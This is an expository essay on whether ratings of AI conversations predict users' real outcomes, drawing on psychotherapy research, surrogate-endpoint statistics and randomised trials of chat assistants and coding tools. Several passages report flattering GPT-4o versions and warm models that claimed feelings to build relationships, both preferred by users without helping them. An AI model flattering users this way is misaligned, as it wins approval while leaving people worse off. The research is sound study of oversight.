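Here u is the spread of quality among therapists in the study divided by the spread among therapists generally, and reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences in quality. Suppose the true correlation is 0.4. If the therapists in a trial vary half as much as therapists generally, the observed correlation falls to 0.21. If half the variation in ratings is also noise, it falls to 0.15. So a fairly strong relationship could produce a correlation like the 0.17 for competence.

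This is less reassuring for an overseer than for a therapist. It would mean that quality matters, but the overseer still has to rely on noisy ratings. Averaging several graders' scores can reduce the noise. Restricted range matters less when the overseer compares replies that differ widely, such as those of an old model and a much better one, because ratings may predict outcomes well in such comparisons. It remains a problem when nearly all the replies are competent and the overseer wants to know which are slightly better.

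### What makes a rating a valid proxy

Even a strong correlation with outcomes would not make a rating a valid proxy measure. Suppose an assistant's sleep advice has no effect on anyone. Users with mild problems describe them clearly, get tidy replies, and sleep 7 hours two months later. Users with severe problems write more confusing messages and sleep 5.5 hours. A grader approves 80% of the chats with mild cases and 40% of the chats with severe ones. With 1,000 users of each kind, the average sleep is:

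- after approved chats: (800 × 7 + 400 × 5.5) / 1,200 = 6.5 hours
- after the other chats: (200 × 7 + 600 × 5.5) / 800 ≈ 5.9 hours

Users whose replies the grader approved slept 0.6 hours more on average, even though the advice had no effect. If the company improved its replies until the grader approved them all, average sleep would stay at 6.25 hours. Comparing users with equally severe problems would remove this misleading association, but only if someone had recorded the severity.

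A patient's progress can also affect the rating. Daniel Strunk, a psychologist quoted in Ohio State University's *Therapist competence matters and more for some patients than others*, points out that patients who have improved may make their therapists look more competent. Strunk's team therefore tested whether competence ratings predicted how 60 people with depression did *after* the rated session, and found that the ratings did. But only six therapists treated all 60 patients, and those who were likely to improve anyway may still have been easier to treat well.

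In a well-known case from medicine, treatment improved a proxy but made the outcome it predicted worse. After a heart attack, people with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with placebo in patients whose irregular beats the drugs had reduced. By 1991, the researchers had reported 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

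To use a rating in place of an outcome, an overseer would want evidence that:

1. among similar users, higher ratings go with better outcomes;
2. when a change to the assistant raises ratings, it also improves outcomes in a randomised comparison;
3. over many such changes, larger gains in ratings go with larger gains in outcomes;
4. the rating captures every important way in which a change affects users.

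The statistician Ross Prentice gave a strict version of the last condition in 1989. Applied to an AI assistant, it is

P(outcome | rating, version) = P(outcome | rating)

Once we know the rating, knowing which version of the assistant a person used should not help us predict the outcome. This would not hold if a new version flattered users and earned the same ratings as the old one but left people worse off.

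Most of the psychotherapy research bears only on the first condition. Testing the second requires deliberately raising the ratings and seeing what happens to patients. Weck, Junga and colleagues (2021) did this by giving therapists feedback on their competence. Independent raters then scored the therapists as more competent, but the study found no evidence that their patients did better. At Penda, the tool raised ratings without a clear effect on treatment failure. Neither study rules out a modest benefit, but an overseer can't assume from them that better ratings will bring better outcomes.

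The third condition needs a series of such comparisons. AI companies could collect them more easily than clinics because they already A/B test new versions. For each new version, a company could record the change in ratings and, two months later, the change in users' sleep. With 800 people in each group, as in the earlier estimate for sleep advice, twenty comparisons would require 32,000 users who agreed to report how they slept.

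## Do good conversations with AI lead to good results for users?

At the Penda clinics, the AI tool advised clinicians, and patients never saw it. In several recent trials, people talked to an AI system themselves, and researchers measured how they were doing days or weeks later. Most of the researchers also had either the users or a grading model assess the conversations at the time, so it is possible to check whether conversations that looked good led to good results.

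### Personal advice compared with talk about hobbies

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of everyday advice run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In the trial, 2,302 people, representative of the UK population, each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests. About 95% came back two to three weeks later and answered questions about their mood, their well-being and whether they had followed the advice.

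The advice looked safe to graders. The researchers had clinicians, career coaches and family counsellors grade sample replies, then trained a small model on those grades. The small model checked every message before the participant saw it, and GPT-4o replaced any message the small model flagged. The researchers read the flagged messages and judged some of them potentially harmful, amounting to 0.09% of all messages. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message.

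Of the users who discussed a personal problem, 75.6% later said they had followed the advice. Yet the personal-problem group's well-being was slightly lower than the hobby group's straight after the conversation, and the two groups were level by the follow-up. The estimated difference was −0.02 (interval −0.07 to 0.04) on a score that combined several questionnaires. Scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation of about one, so any advantage over talking about hobbies was probably very small.

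What this says about the benefit of advice depends on the comparison group. We can split the benefit into two parts:

benefit of advice = (advice − hobby chat) + (hobby chat − no chat)

In the trial, well-being differed very little between people who got personal advice and people who chatted about hobbies. The trial can't measure the difference between hobby chat and no chat, because everyone talked to an AI. The advice probably improved well-being about as much as 20 minutes of friendly conversation about gardening does, which may be not at all. A company can use the trial to judge whether its advice adds anything to a pleasant conversation, but not whether people are better off for using the assistant at all.

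The hobby group also received advice, and 59.5% of them said they had followed it. The trial therefore compared advice about personal problems with advice about lighter subjects. General well-being is also a crude measure, because a user who followed good career advice might benefit next year without feeling any different after three weeks.

Even so, the hobby group helps prevent two mistakes. One is to conclude that advice about personal problems worked because people who followed it improved more than those who didn't. The same was true of people who followed advice about their hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to act on advice and to feel better. The other mistake is to blame the advice for everyone who got worse. About 6–8% of participants in each group developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above a clinical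 threshold. Someone who read only the conversations about personal problems might have blamed the advice for those cases, without knowing that they were about as common among people who had talked about hobbies.

### Warm and flattering assistants

Other researchers changed only the assistant's manner. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions. These ranged from a cold one that was formal and distant to a warm one that joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a relationship with the user. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one version, to talk to for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

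After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. First-day ratings therefore overstated even the advantage that similar users would report a month later. Developers usually train assistants on ratings of single conversations. The warm versions also lifted people's mood slightly more in the moment, but after four weeks they had made no detectable difference to emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social contact).

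Kirk and colleagues also randomly varied the topic and whether the assistant remembered earlier conversations, and they asked people how helpful each conversation was as well as how engaging. The results show that it matters what a rater is asked:

| Comparison | Engaging, average over the month | Helpful, average over the month | Emotional health after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm versions against cold | +7.4 points | no clear difference | no clear difference |
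| Personal topics against politics | no clear difference | −4.3 points | −0.06 standard deviations |
| Memory against no memory | no clear difference | no clear difference | no clear difference |

The helpfulness ratings matched the direction of later emotional health in all three comparisons, while the engagement ratings matched it only in the memory comparison. This is slim evidence because the one difference in health was tiny, but it suggests that some ratings are better proxies than others.

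Ratings may also change simply because people get used to an assistant. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people talk with an assistant about relationships on five consecutive days. How useful they found it and how close they felt to it depended more on repeated use than on whether the researchers had personalised it.

A third trial casts doubt on helpfulness ratings. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the user was doing or considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, because flattery could do harm there.

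People found the flattering version more understanding and more helpful than the others. They also felt better after talking to it and were more inclined to act on its advice. But over the three weeks they were less satisfied with their social lives than people who had the neutral version, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7. The difference is small, since a random person with the neutral version would be more satisfied than a random person with the flattering one about 56% of the time. People with the flattering version spent as much time with others as before, so the change was in how they felt about that time.

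The social satisfaction result should be read with caution, because the researchers had listed it in advance only as an exploratory measure, and flattery had no clear effect on several of their main measures, such as how well people felt understood by others. Its effect on emotional well-being was no different from that of the neutral or challenging versions. The group without AI answered questions only at the start and the end, so we can't tell whether the neutral version raised or lowered weekly satisfaction.

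In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions and choose one to continue with, and 54.6% chose the flattering version. Those people tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Daily conversations about personal matters

A French trial had the comparison group that the UK advice trial lacked. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026), Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked half of their adult participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that 12,365 people took part and that those who talked to an AI rated the conversations as enjoyable.

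At the end of the month, they were lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than the control group. They also reported more depressive feelings and ate more dinners alone. The number of dinners is a useful check because it depends less on someone's mood when answering the survey than a loneliness score does.

*Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), Fréget and colleagues' plan for the trial, described two possibilities. Daily conversations might help people work through their feelings, making them less lonely, and people would then probably find the conversations pleasant. Or the conversations might keep people's attention on their problems, making them feel worse, and some might then enjoy the conversations less. The outcomes fit the second possibility, even though the pleasantness ratings fit the first.

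The effects may be small. The researchers planned a sample large enough to detect differences of 0.06 standard deviations, which are far too small to notice in one person. They also measured the effect of asking people to talk to an AI every day, including people who would never have chosen to. Someone who turns to an assistant at a difficult moment may benefit more.

A smaller study, *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, followed 296 first-term university students for two weeks. Some texted a supportive chatbot, some texted a student they didn't know and some kept a journal. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that the chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did. A grader who scored the messages for empathy would therefore have preferred the chatbot, but the article reports that only the students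 who texted another student became less lonely.

### Apps that improved well-being

Two trials of purpose-built apps had better results. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot talks to students about how they feel and suggests activities such as taking a walk or complimenting someone. They randomly assigned 486 students at three US colleges to use the app for six weeks or to wait for access.

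Students liked the app. They used it about three and a half days a week, though the researchers had asked for only two, and 58% said without prompting that it had improved their general well-being. On questionnaires, students with the app reported more positive feelings, less loneliness and a stronger sense of belonging than students on the waiting list, but no less depression, anxiety or stress.

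The benefits are less certain than that list suggests. Six of the twelve main outcomes favoured the app, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.05. If the app did nothing, we would expect fewer than one such result on average, but none of the six would remain significant after a strict correction for testing twelve outcomes. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third holds shares in it. The waiting-list group had nothing to use in place of the app, so some of the benefit may have come from taking part in a programme that students expected to help.

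Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) report stronger evidence from Mexico in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*. They declare no financial ties to the app they tested, Mindsurf, which combines an AI chatbot with exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. They recruited 1,964 women with at least mild distress and gave a random half of them free access to the app. Over six months, access improved mental health by 0.29 standard deviations, which is similar to many estimates for psychotherapy. On average, 50% of the women with access had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of those without. Women with access also missed 16% less work.

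They also slept about 10 minutes (0.17 hours) longer a night, a little over half the benefit imagined earlier for the woman with the new job. The women reported their own bedtimes and waking times, but Angelucci and colleagues found little sign that participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. For example, telling some of them what the study was testing did not increase the measured effects.

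To protect the women's privacy, the researchers did not see the conversations, so nobody knows whether a grader would have approved of them. The benefits lasted even though use of the app fell, perhaps because many women kept up the routines they had learned. In the first week, 82% of the women with access used the app, but by the end of six months only about 10% did. Companies often treat use as a sign of value, and by that standard the app looked like a failure. Giving some women access for six months instead of three increased use by 39% but brought no further benefit.

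Either of two differences could explain why these apps helped when the daily conversations in France did harm. The women in Mexico were distressed and had signed up for help, so they had more to gain than a general sample of adults. Both apps also directed people towards things to do away from the screen, while the French participants only had to talk. Separating these explanations would take a trial that gave the same people both kinds of product. The choice of comparison group can't be the whole explanation, because the French trial also compared users with people who had been given nothing.

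### Programmers who felt faster

Programming speed is easier to measure than well-being. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether AI tools speed up experienced programmers. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

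These developers had seen all of their own sessions and knew the work better than a paid rater would, but they still got the direction of the effect wrong. This may be partly because a session with AI doesn't show how long the task would have taken without it, so they had to guess.

The tools have improved a great deal since then. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones:

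| | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, ten of the original developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR thinks these newer figures probably understate the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. So the experiment missed many of the tasks where AI helps most. Any outcome study of a popular assistant could have this problem, because people who value the help are less willing to go without it.

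METR has responded by comparing AI tools with each other. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a small pilot METR published in November 2026, participants spent eight hours making a program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Like the UK advice trial, the pilot compared two kinds of help, so it doesn't show how much either improves on no help.

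So we can learn little about current tools from the slowdown of early 2025. The gap between the speed people felt and the speed METR measured may stay relevant for longer, but it comes from just 16 people. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers early this year, and the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier result, gave lower estimates of the value AI added than any other group. METR doubts that the gains are as large as reported, but the only study it knew of that had both asked people about their speed and measured it in an experiment was its own.

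Even a correct measurement of speed can mislead if speed isn't the outcome that matters. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but the firms' output of software did not rise by as much. With AI agents, colleagues took longer to review the code and sent more of it back for changes. A programmer who finishes a task sooner may be passing some of the work to colleagues, which wouldn't show up in the transcript or in the time the task took.

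### Whether a reader could have predicted the results

A careful reader of the transcripts might have foreseen some of these results. Ibrahim and colleagues analysed the advice in their trial and found that the flattering version gave advice that was more self-centred and less considerate of other people. A grader looking for that could have ranked it below the neutral version, even though users preferred it. In the UK advice trial, graders checked for harmful advice and found very little. This fits the later outcomes, since people who received the advice were no more likely to get worse than people who talked about hobbies. But it would have been a mistake to infer from the low rate of harmful advice that the advice was helping people.

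The student study is a harder case. The chatbot was more empathetic, but UBC News also reports that students were more likely to return the empathy when they were texting a person. Someone reading the messages could have seen this, but might not have known beforehand to give it more weight than the chatbot's own empathy. The researchers offered it as an explanation after they knew who had become less lonely.

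Experts predicted the Mexican results poorly. Before the results were known, Angelucci and colleagues asked economists and mental health specialists to forecast the app's effect. The experts predicted an improvement of 0.13 standard deviations after three weeks, but the measured effect at one month was about 0.30. They had no transcripts to read, so their error is better evidence of how hard such effects are to guess than of how useful it is to read transcripts.

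Luettgau and colleagues partly tested whether good conversations lead to good results. They had models score transcripts on several features and checked whether the scores predicted who would follow the advice. People were more likely to say they had followed the advice if their conversation contained more suggestions for its length, but the researchers did not vary the rate of suggestions, so they can't say it was the cause. The overall sycophancy score did not predict whether people followed advice, although a later exploratory analysis linked flattery to following it. People who followed personal advice gained no more than people who followed advice about hobbies, so predicting who will follow advice is not enough to predict who will benefit.

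The obvious next step is to test whether transcript scores predict later well-being. About 2,190 people in that trial completed the follow-up, enough to detect a correlation as small as 0.06. Cachia and colleagues call for similar work using conversations with Flourish. The French and Mexican trials can't be used for this because the researchers did not collect the conversations.

Such a correlation could still mislead, because readers might be noticing which users were already doing well. A fairer test would give readers transcripts from two randomly assigned versions of an assistant and ask which version's users were better off a month later. Each pair of versions would count as one prediction, however many users it involved. A researcher would need about 47 pairs with a real difference in outcomes to distinguish readers who are right 70% of the time from readers who are guessing. The trials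 described here include only a handful of pairs, and in most of them the difference was close to zero.

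## How comparable users are found, and how far they resemble the person judged

Most of the trials described so far report an average over everyone who took part. An outcome analyst instead wants an estimate for people like the woman with the new job, and so has to decide what "like" means. The two main options are to match people on traits such as age and sleep (nearest neighbours) or on how they responded to other things (collaborative filtering).

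### Matching on traits

Psychotherapy researchers borrowed the nearest-neighbour method from avalanche forecasters. *Predicting personalized process-outcome associations in psychotherapy using machine learning approaches* (Rubel, Zilcha-Mano and colleagues, 2019) explains that forecasters record each day's temperature, air pressure and other conditions. To judge the risk on a given day, they find the 30 or so most similar past days and count how many had an avalanche. If six of 30 did, they put the risk at 20%.

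To estimate the benefit of AI help, an analyst would:

1. **Choose the traits.** These should be things known before the help that could affect its benefit, such as age, hours of sleep and shift work.
2. **Put them on one scale.** Divide each trait by its standard deviation, so that years and hours become comparable.
3. **Compute the distance** between the user and every past user.
4. **Average the k closest**, once among people who got the help and once among people who didn't, and subtract.

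The usual distance is the Euclidean one, where a and b are two people's values on each trait and s is the trait's standard deviation:

distance = √[((a₁ − b₁)/s₁)² + ((a₂ − b₂)/s₂)² + …]

Suppose the standard deviation is 12 years for age and one hour for sleep. The woman is 41 and sleeps five hours. One past user was 44 and slept seven hours, and another was 51 and slept five. Without scaling, the 44-year-old is closer (a distance of 3.6 against 10), because a year counts as much as an hour. With scaling, the 51-year-old is closer (0.8 against 2.0), which makes more sense for advice about sleep. But scaling also involves a judgment, since it treats a 12-year difference in age as equal in importance to a one-hour difference in sleep.

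Matching users on more traits makes the matches more relevant but harder to find. If an assistant has a million users and the analyst uses ten unrelated yes/no traits, each split evenly, about 1,000 users will match the person being judged on all ten. With twenty traits, only about one will.

### Matching on past responses

Collaborative filtering needs no traits. Film sites and online shops use it to make recommendations. It starts from a table with a row for each person and a column for each item. Suppose four users have rated three kinds of sleep help from 1 to 5, and the woman has not yet tried the relaxation exercise:

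| | Fixed wake time | Writing down worries | Relaxation exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | 5 | 2 | ? |
| User A | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| User B | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| User C | 5 | 3 | 5 |

We first measure how far each user's ratings are from the woman's on the two kinds of help they have all rated. The distances are 1.41 for A, 4.24 for B and 1 for C. We can turn these into similarities with 1/(1 + distance), which gives 0.41, 0.19 and 0.50. The prediction is the average of the three users' ratings of the exercise, weighted by similarity:

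(0.41 × 4 + 0.19 × 1 + 0.50 × 5) / (0.41 + 0.19 + 0.50) ≈ 3.9

The plain average is 3.3. The prediction is higher because the users who agree with the woman liked the exercise.

Large systems often use matrix factorisation instead, which summarises each person and each item in a few numbers:

predicted rating = μ + b(user) + b(item) + p(user) · q(item)

Here μ is the average of all the ratings, the two b terms allow for generous raters and popular items, and p and q are short lists of numbers that the system multiplies together and adds up. The system chooses the values that minimise

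Σ (actual − predicted)² + λ(‖p‖² + ‖q‖²)

The sum covers only known ratings, and the λ term penalises large values to keep the system from fitting noise. If the woman and the exercise have one number each, hers might be p = 0.9 and the exercise's q = 0.5. If μ is 3.4, her b is 0.1 and the exercise's b is zero, the predicted rating is 3.4 + 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.5) = 3.95, or about 4. The numbers p and q might reflect a preference for routines over reflection, but nobody has to name that preference or describe the exercise.

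In *Recommending new movies*, Pilászy and Tikk (2009) found that ten ratings from other users were more useful than a film's metadata (its catalogue information) for predicting how users would rate a film new to a service. This agrees with the speed-dating experiment, but a catalogue entry contains much less information than a transcript. The result suggests that overseers would learn more from ten users' reactions than from the label "advice on waking times", but not that they would learn more from those reactions than from reading the advice itself.

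The method works badly for newcomers, which recommender researchers call the cold-start problem. GroupLens' *Recommending for new users is surprisingly difficult* describes a test on past ratings from the film site MovieLens. On most measures, the best algorithm needed two or three ratings from a user before it beat predicting each film's average rating. It needed at least four to beat an average adjusted for how generously the user rated films. Another common algorithm needed at least 13 to make more accurate predictions than the plain average. People can rate four films in a minute, but if the woman tried four kinds of sleep help for two months each, she would be most of a year into her new job before the system had much data about her.

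A more basic limit is that these tables usually contain ratings, so the method predicts what people will like, which can differ from what helps them. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which the Chinese retailer Alibaba gave a random half of 5,940 customer-service agents an AI tool that suggested diagnoses and solutions. Customers rated the agents who had the tool slightly higher, but came back within three days with the same problem just as often. A system trained on the ratings would have counted the tool as an improvement, although it resolved no more problems.

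An analyst could fill the table with hours of sleep instead and add a column for no advice. The estimated benefit of a kind of advice would then be the difference between the predicted entries for that advice and for no advice in the same row. But most of the table would be empty, and people who try several kinds of help usually do so because the earlier ones failed.

### Predicting who improves and predicting what helps

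Psychotherapy researchers have tested the nearest-neighbours method on two questions and got opposite results. Lutz, Leach and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting change for individual psychotherapy clients based on their nearest neighbors*, predicted how quickly 203 clients in the United Kingdom would improve. According to Lutz, Stulz and colleagues (2009), in *Methodological Background of Decision Rules and Feedback Tools for Outcomes Management*, the researchers put six traits, including age and severity of depression, on a common scale, found the 10, 20 or 50 clients most similar to each client, and averaged those clients' rates of change.

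The neighbours predicted rates of change better than a multilevel model, a type of statistical model often used to produce expected recovery curves. The multilevel model used the same six traits but assumed that each trait affected everyone's progress in the same way. The neighbours' advantage was less clear in predicting how much a client's symptoms would vary from session to session.

Rubel and colleagues tried to predict something closer to benefit: how much a patient's symptoms depended on the working alliance (the bond between patient and therapist and their agreement about goals and tasks). For each of 741 patients at an outpatient clinic, they estimated how well the alliance in one session predicted symptoms at the next, after allowing for current symptoms. If data from a patient's neighbours could predict this figure, a therapist would know in advance which patients needed the most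 attention to the alliance.

The researchers set aside 251 patients for testing and used the other 490 as possible neighbours. From 95 traits recorded at intake, an algorithm picked 11 that seemed to matter. The results for the test patients were:

| Neighbours used | Correlation between prediction and actual figure | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
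| 100 | −0.01 | 0.20 |
| 300 | −0.07 | 0.20 |
| All 490 | no individual predictions | 0.19 |

The predictions were unrelated to the actual figures, however many neighbours the researchers used. The error fell as they added neighbours, and it was lowest when they ignored similarity and predicted the same average for every patient.

Rubel and colleagues offer several explanations. The figure they were trying to predict was a noisy estimate from one patient's sessions. With only 490 candidates, even the most similar patients may not have been very similar. They also gave all 11 traits equal weight, and traits recorded at intake may not determine how the alliance will affect someone. An AI company could fix some of this with more users and better weights, but these would not help if the traits it records have little to do with who benefits.

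Neighbours may still help people choose between treatments. In a study that Lutz, Stulz and colleagues describe, two forms of therapy worked about equally well on average, but for about 27% of patients the neighbours' results meaningfully favoured one of them. Some of those differences could be due to chance. A trial could test the predictions by giving them to a random half of therapists and comparing patients' results between the two halves.

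### How many neighbours to use

The pattern in the 741-patient study reflects a general trade-off. When an analyst uses the average of k people to estimate the true average for people exactly like the user, the expected squared error is

variance/k + bias²

The first term shrinks as k grows, because chance differences between people average out. But a larger group has to include people who are less like the user, so the bias tends to grow. An estimate of benefit subtracts one average from another, which doubles the first term.

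Suppose sleep has a standard deviation of one hour, and the bias grows as in this invented example:

| People in each group | Error from chance (hours) | Bias (hours) | Typical total error (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 800 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The 50 closest people match the person very well but give a poor estimate. Among the 741 patients, widening the group seems to have added almost no bias, presumably because the traits did not identify people who were really alike.

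For a yes/no outcome such as recovery, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the base rate. If half of similar users recover and the analyst has 50 neighbours on each side, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.5 × 0.5/50 + 0.5 × 0.5/50) = 0.10

If 60% of the helped neighbours recovered and 50% of the others did, the estimated benefit would be 10 percentage points, but the true benefit could be anywhere from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 30. Very small groups also raise privacy problems.

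### Averages that hide opposite effects

People who favour transcript judgment can object that even a perfectly measured average may be wrong for a particular user, because the same help can affect people differently. This variation is called heterogeneity. If advice adds half an hour of sleep for half of users and takes half an hour from the rest, the average benefit is zero, and the analyst would report that the advice does nothing even though it affects everyone.

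With yes/no outcomes, the average can hide even more. If 50% of people recover with the advice and 50% without it, the advice may have affected nobody, or it may have cured half of them and prevented the other half from recovering. A larger trial would not distinguish these cases, because both produce the same two rates. The analyst can only look for a recorded trait that separates the people the advice helps from those it harms.

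Groups with similar average outcomes can also differ widely in how individual patients fare. Lutz, Stulz and colleagues describe two groups of therapy patients who improved by almost the same amount on average (0.55 and 0.54 standard deviations). In one group, patients changed steadily, 19% improved reliably and nobody got reliably worse. In the other, scores fluctuated from session to session, 44% improved reliably and 13% got reliably worse. Because everyone was in therapy, these figures don't show how much therapy helped, but a clinic that looked only at the averages would have missed the patients who got worse.

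Aaron Fisher, John Medaglia and Bertus Jeronimus (2018) made a broader version of the objection in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*. They used six studies that measured people repeatedly to compare how people differ from one another with how each person varies over time. The averages agreed fairly well, but variance was two to four times larger within individuals than within groups. An analyst could therefore be about right on average but far too confident about one user. Their data do not show how much the effects of help differ between people, because that would require comparing people with and without help.

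### AI advice for Kenyan entrepreneurs

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) make such a comparison in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They recruited 640 people in Kenya who ran small businesses, from poultry farms to internet cafés. A randomly chosen half got an assistant built on GPT-4, which they could message on WhatsApp and which answered most questions with three to five suggestions. The other half got business guides, which only one participant later mentioned using. The researchers surveyed revenue and profits three times before the trial and four times afterwards.

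The working paper gives effects in standard deviations, while the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gives slightly revised results as percentages:

| Businesses | Effect in working paper | 95% interval | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | no detectable effect |
| Below-median performance beforehand | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | nearly 10% worse |
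| Above-median performance beforehand | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | perhaps over 15% better |

The harm to weaker businesses is better established than the gain to stronger ones. In their online appendix, Otis and colleagues report p-values of 0.02 for the harm and 0.09 for the gain, after correcting for testing several effects. They planned the split by earlier performance before they saw the results, so it is less likely that they found a difference by searching for one.

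They also compared men with women, and people who already used ChatGPT weekly with those who didn't, and found no clear difference. An AI company might well know its users' gender and past use but not their profits. If it had matched people on those two traits, it would have found no effect and missed the harm.

Owners of weaker and stronger businesses asked similar questions and got similar advice, so the conversations would not easily have revealed the difference either. Otis and colleagues trained a model to tell the two groups apart from their questions. It was right 49.2% of the time, while always guessing the larger group would have been right 51.8% of the time. It did no better with the assistant's answers. A skilled reader might still have noticed, for example, that some of the advice was risky for anyone who couldn't tell whether it suited their business.

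Owners of weaker and stronger businesses followed different advice. Among the weaker businesses, about 53% of owners with the assistant reported discounts or advertising, compared with 41% of those without it. Owners of stronger businesses reported more specific changes, such as finding another source of power during blackouts. The researchers looked for this explanation of the difference in performance after seeing the results, so it is less certain than the difference itself. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School there is some evidence that human coaches can help people choose among an AI's suggestions.

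### Whether the same people gain elsewhere

Ni and colleagues found the reverse in the Alibaba trial, where they divided the agents into fifths by their earlier customer ratings. Access to the tool raised the bottom fifth's ratings by 0.81 points out of 5 and lowered the top fifth's by 0.28. The top fifth's customers also came back with the same problem slightly more often (by 0.9 percentage points), with no clear change for the other agents. The researchers suggest that the tool disrupted the best agents' work. When these agents used it, they spent longer away from each chat dealing with other customers and replied more slowly.

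*Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI materials for university students, offers a way to reconcile such results. It argues that AI narrows gaps when it supplies expertise that weaker users lack or does a task it reliably does well, and widens them when users have to decide for themselves what to accept. Alibaba's agents could also ignore suggestions, so discretion alone can't explain the difference, but the suggestions they received covered a narrow range of routine problems. Sleep advice from a general assistant is probably closer to the Kenyan case, because the user has to decide which suggestions fit her life.

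Education studies disagree about which traits predict who gains from AI. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, recruited 179 students to spend three days learning about language models, with or without ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT scored higher on average (0.56 against 0.48 out of 1). Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained, but skill in questioning the AI and checking its answers did. It is unclear how that skill was measured, because the paper first lists it among the students' self-assessments and later describes it as inferred from their behaviour. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026), a randomised study of 318 students, found that those with more prior knowledge or from higher-ranked universities tended to gain more, and linked this to their more active and critical use of the AI.

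An overseer therefore can't assume that the people who gained from one assistant will gain from another. The trait that matters may also be one nobody records in advance. A transcript can help, because a reader can see whether a user questions the assistant or accepts everything. But the analyst can't simply match users on that behaviour, since people who got no help have no conversation to compare. The company could instead match users on their opening messages, if it waited for each message before randomly choosing which version of the assistant would reply.

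### The reference class problem

Even with every trait on record, the analyst would have to choose which ones define the group. Suppose sleep advice adds 0.4 hours on average for women in their forties and 0.1 hours for people starting a new job. The woman belongs to both groups, and neither contains the other. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes Hans Reichenbach, who wrote in 1949 that a single event may belong to many reference classes, "from which different probabilities will result".

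According to *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, Reichenbach's solution was to prefer the most specific class that has suitable statistics. Here that would be women in their forties who are starting a new job. But with only 50 such women on each side, the estimate could easily be compatible with both 0.4 and 0.1. A still narrower class would describe the woman better but contain even fewer people.

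The same difficulty arises in medicine. In *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010), Stern points out that valid methods can give the same patient very different risks. Stern explains that a person belongs to many groups at once and may have no single "true" risk. Good performance across a group doesn't show which estimate to use for one patient. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the people to whom it gives a 30% chance of recovery do recover. A model that gives everyone the overall recovery rate is therefore calibrated, even though it gives no information about how their chances differ.

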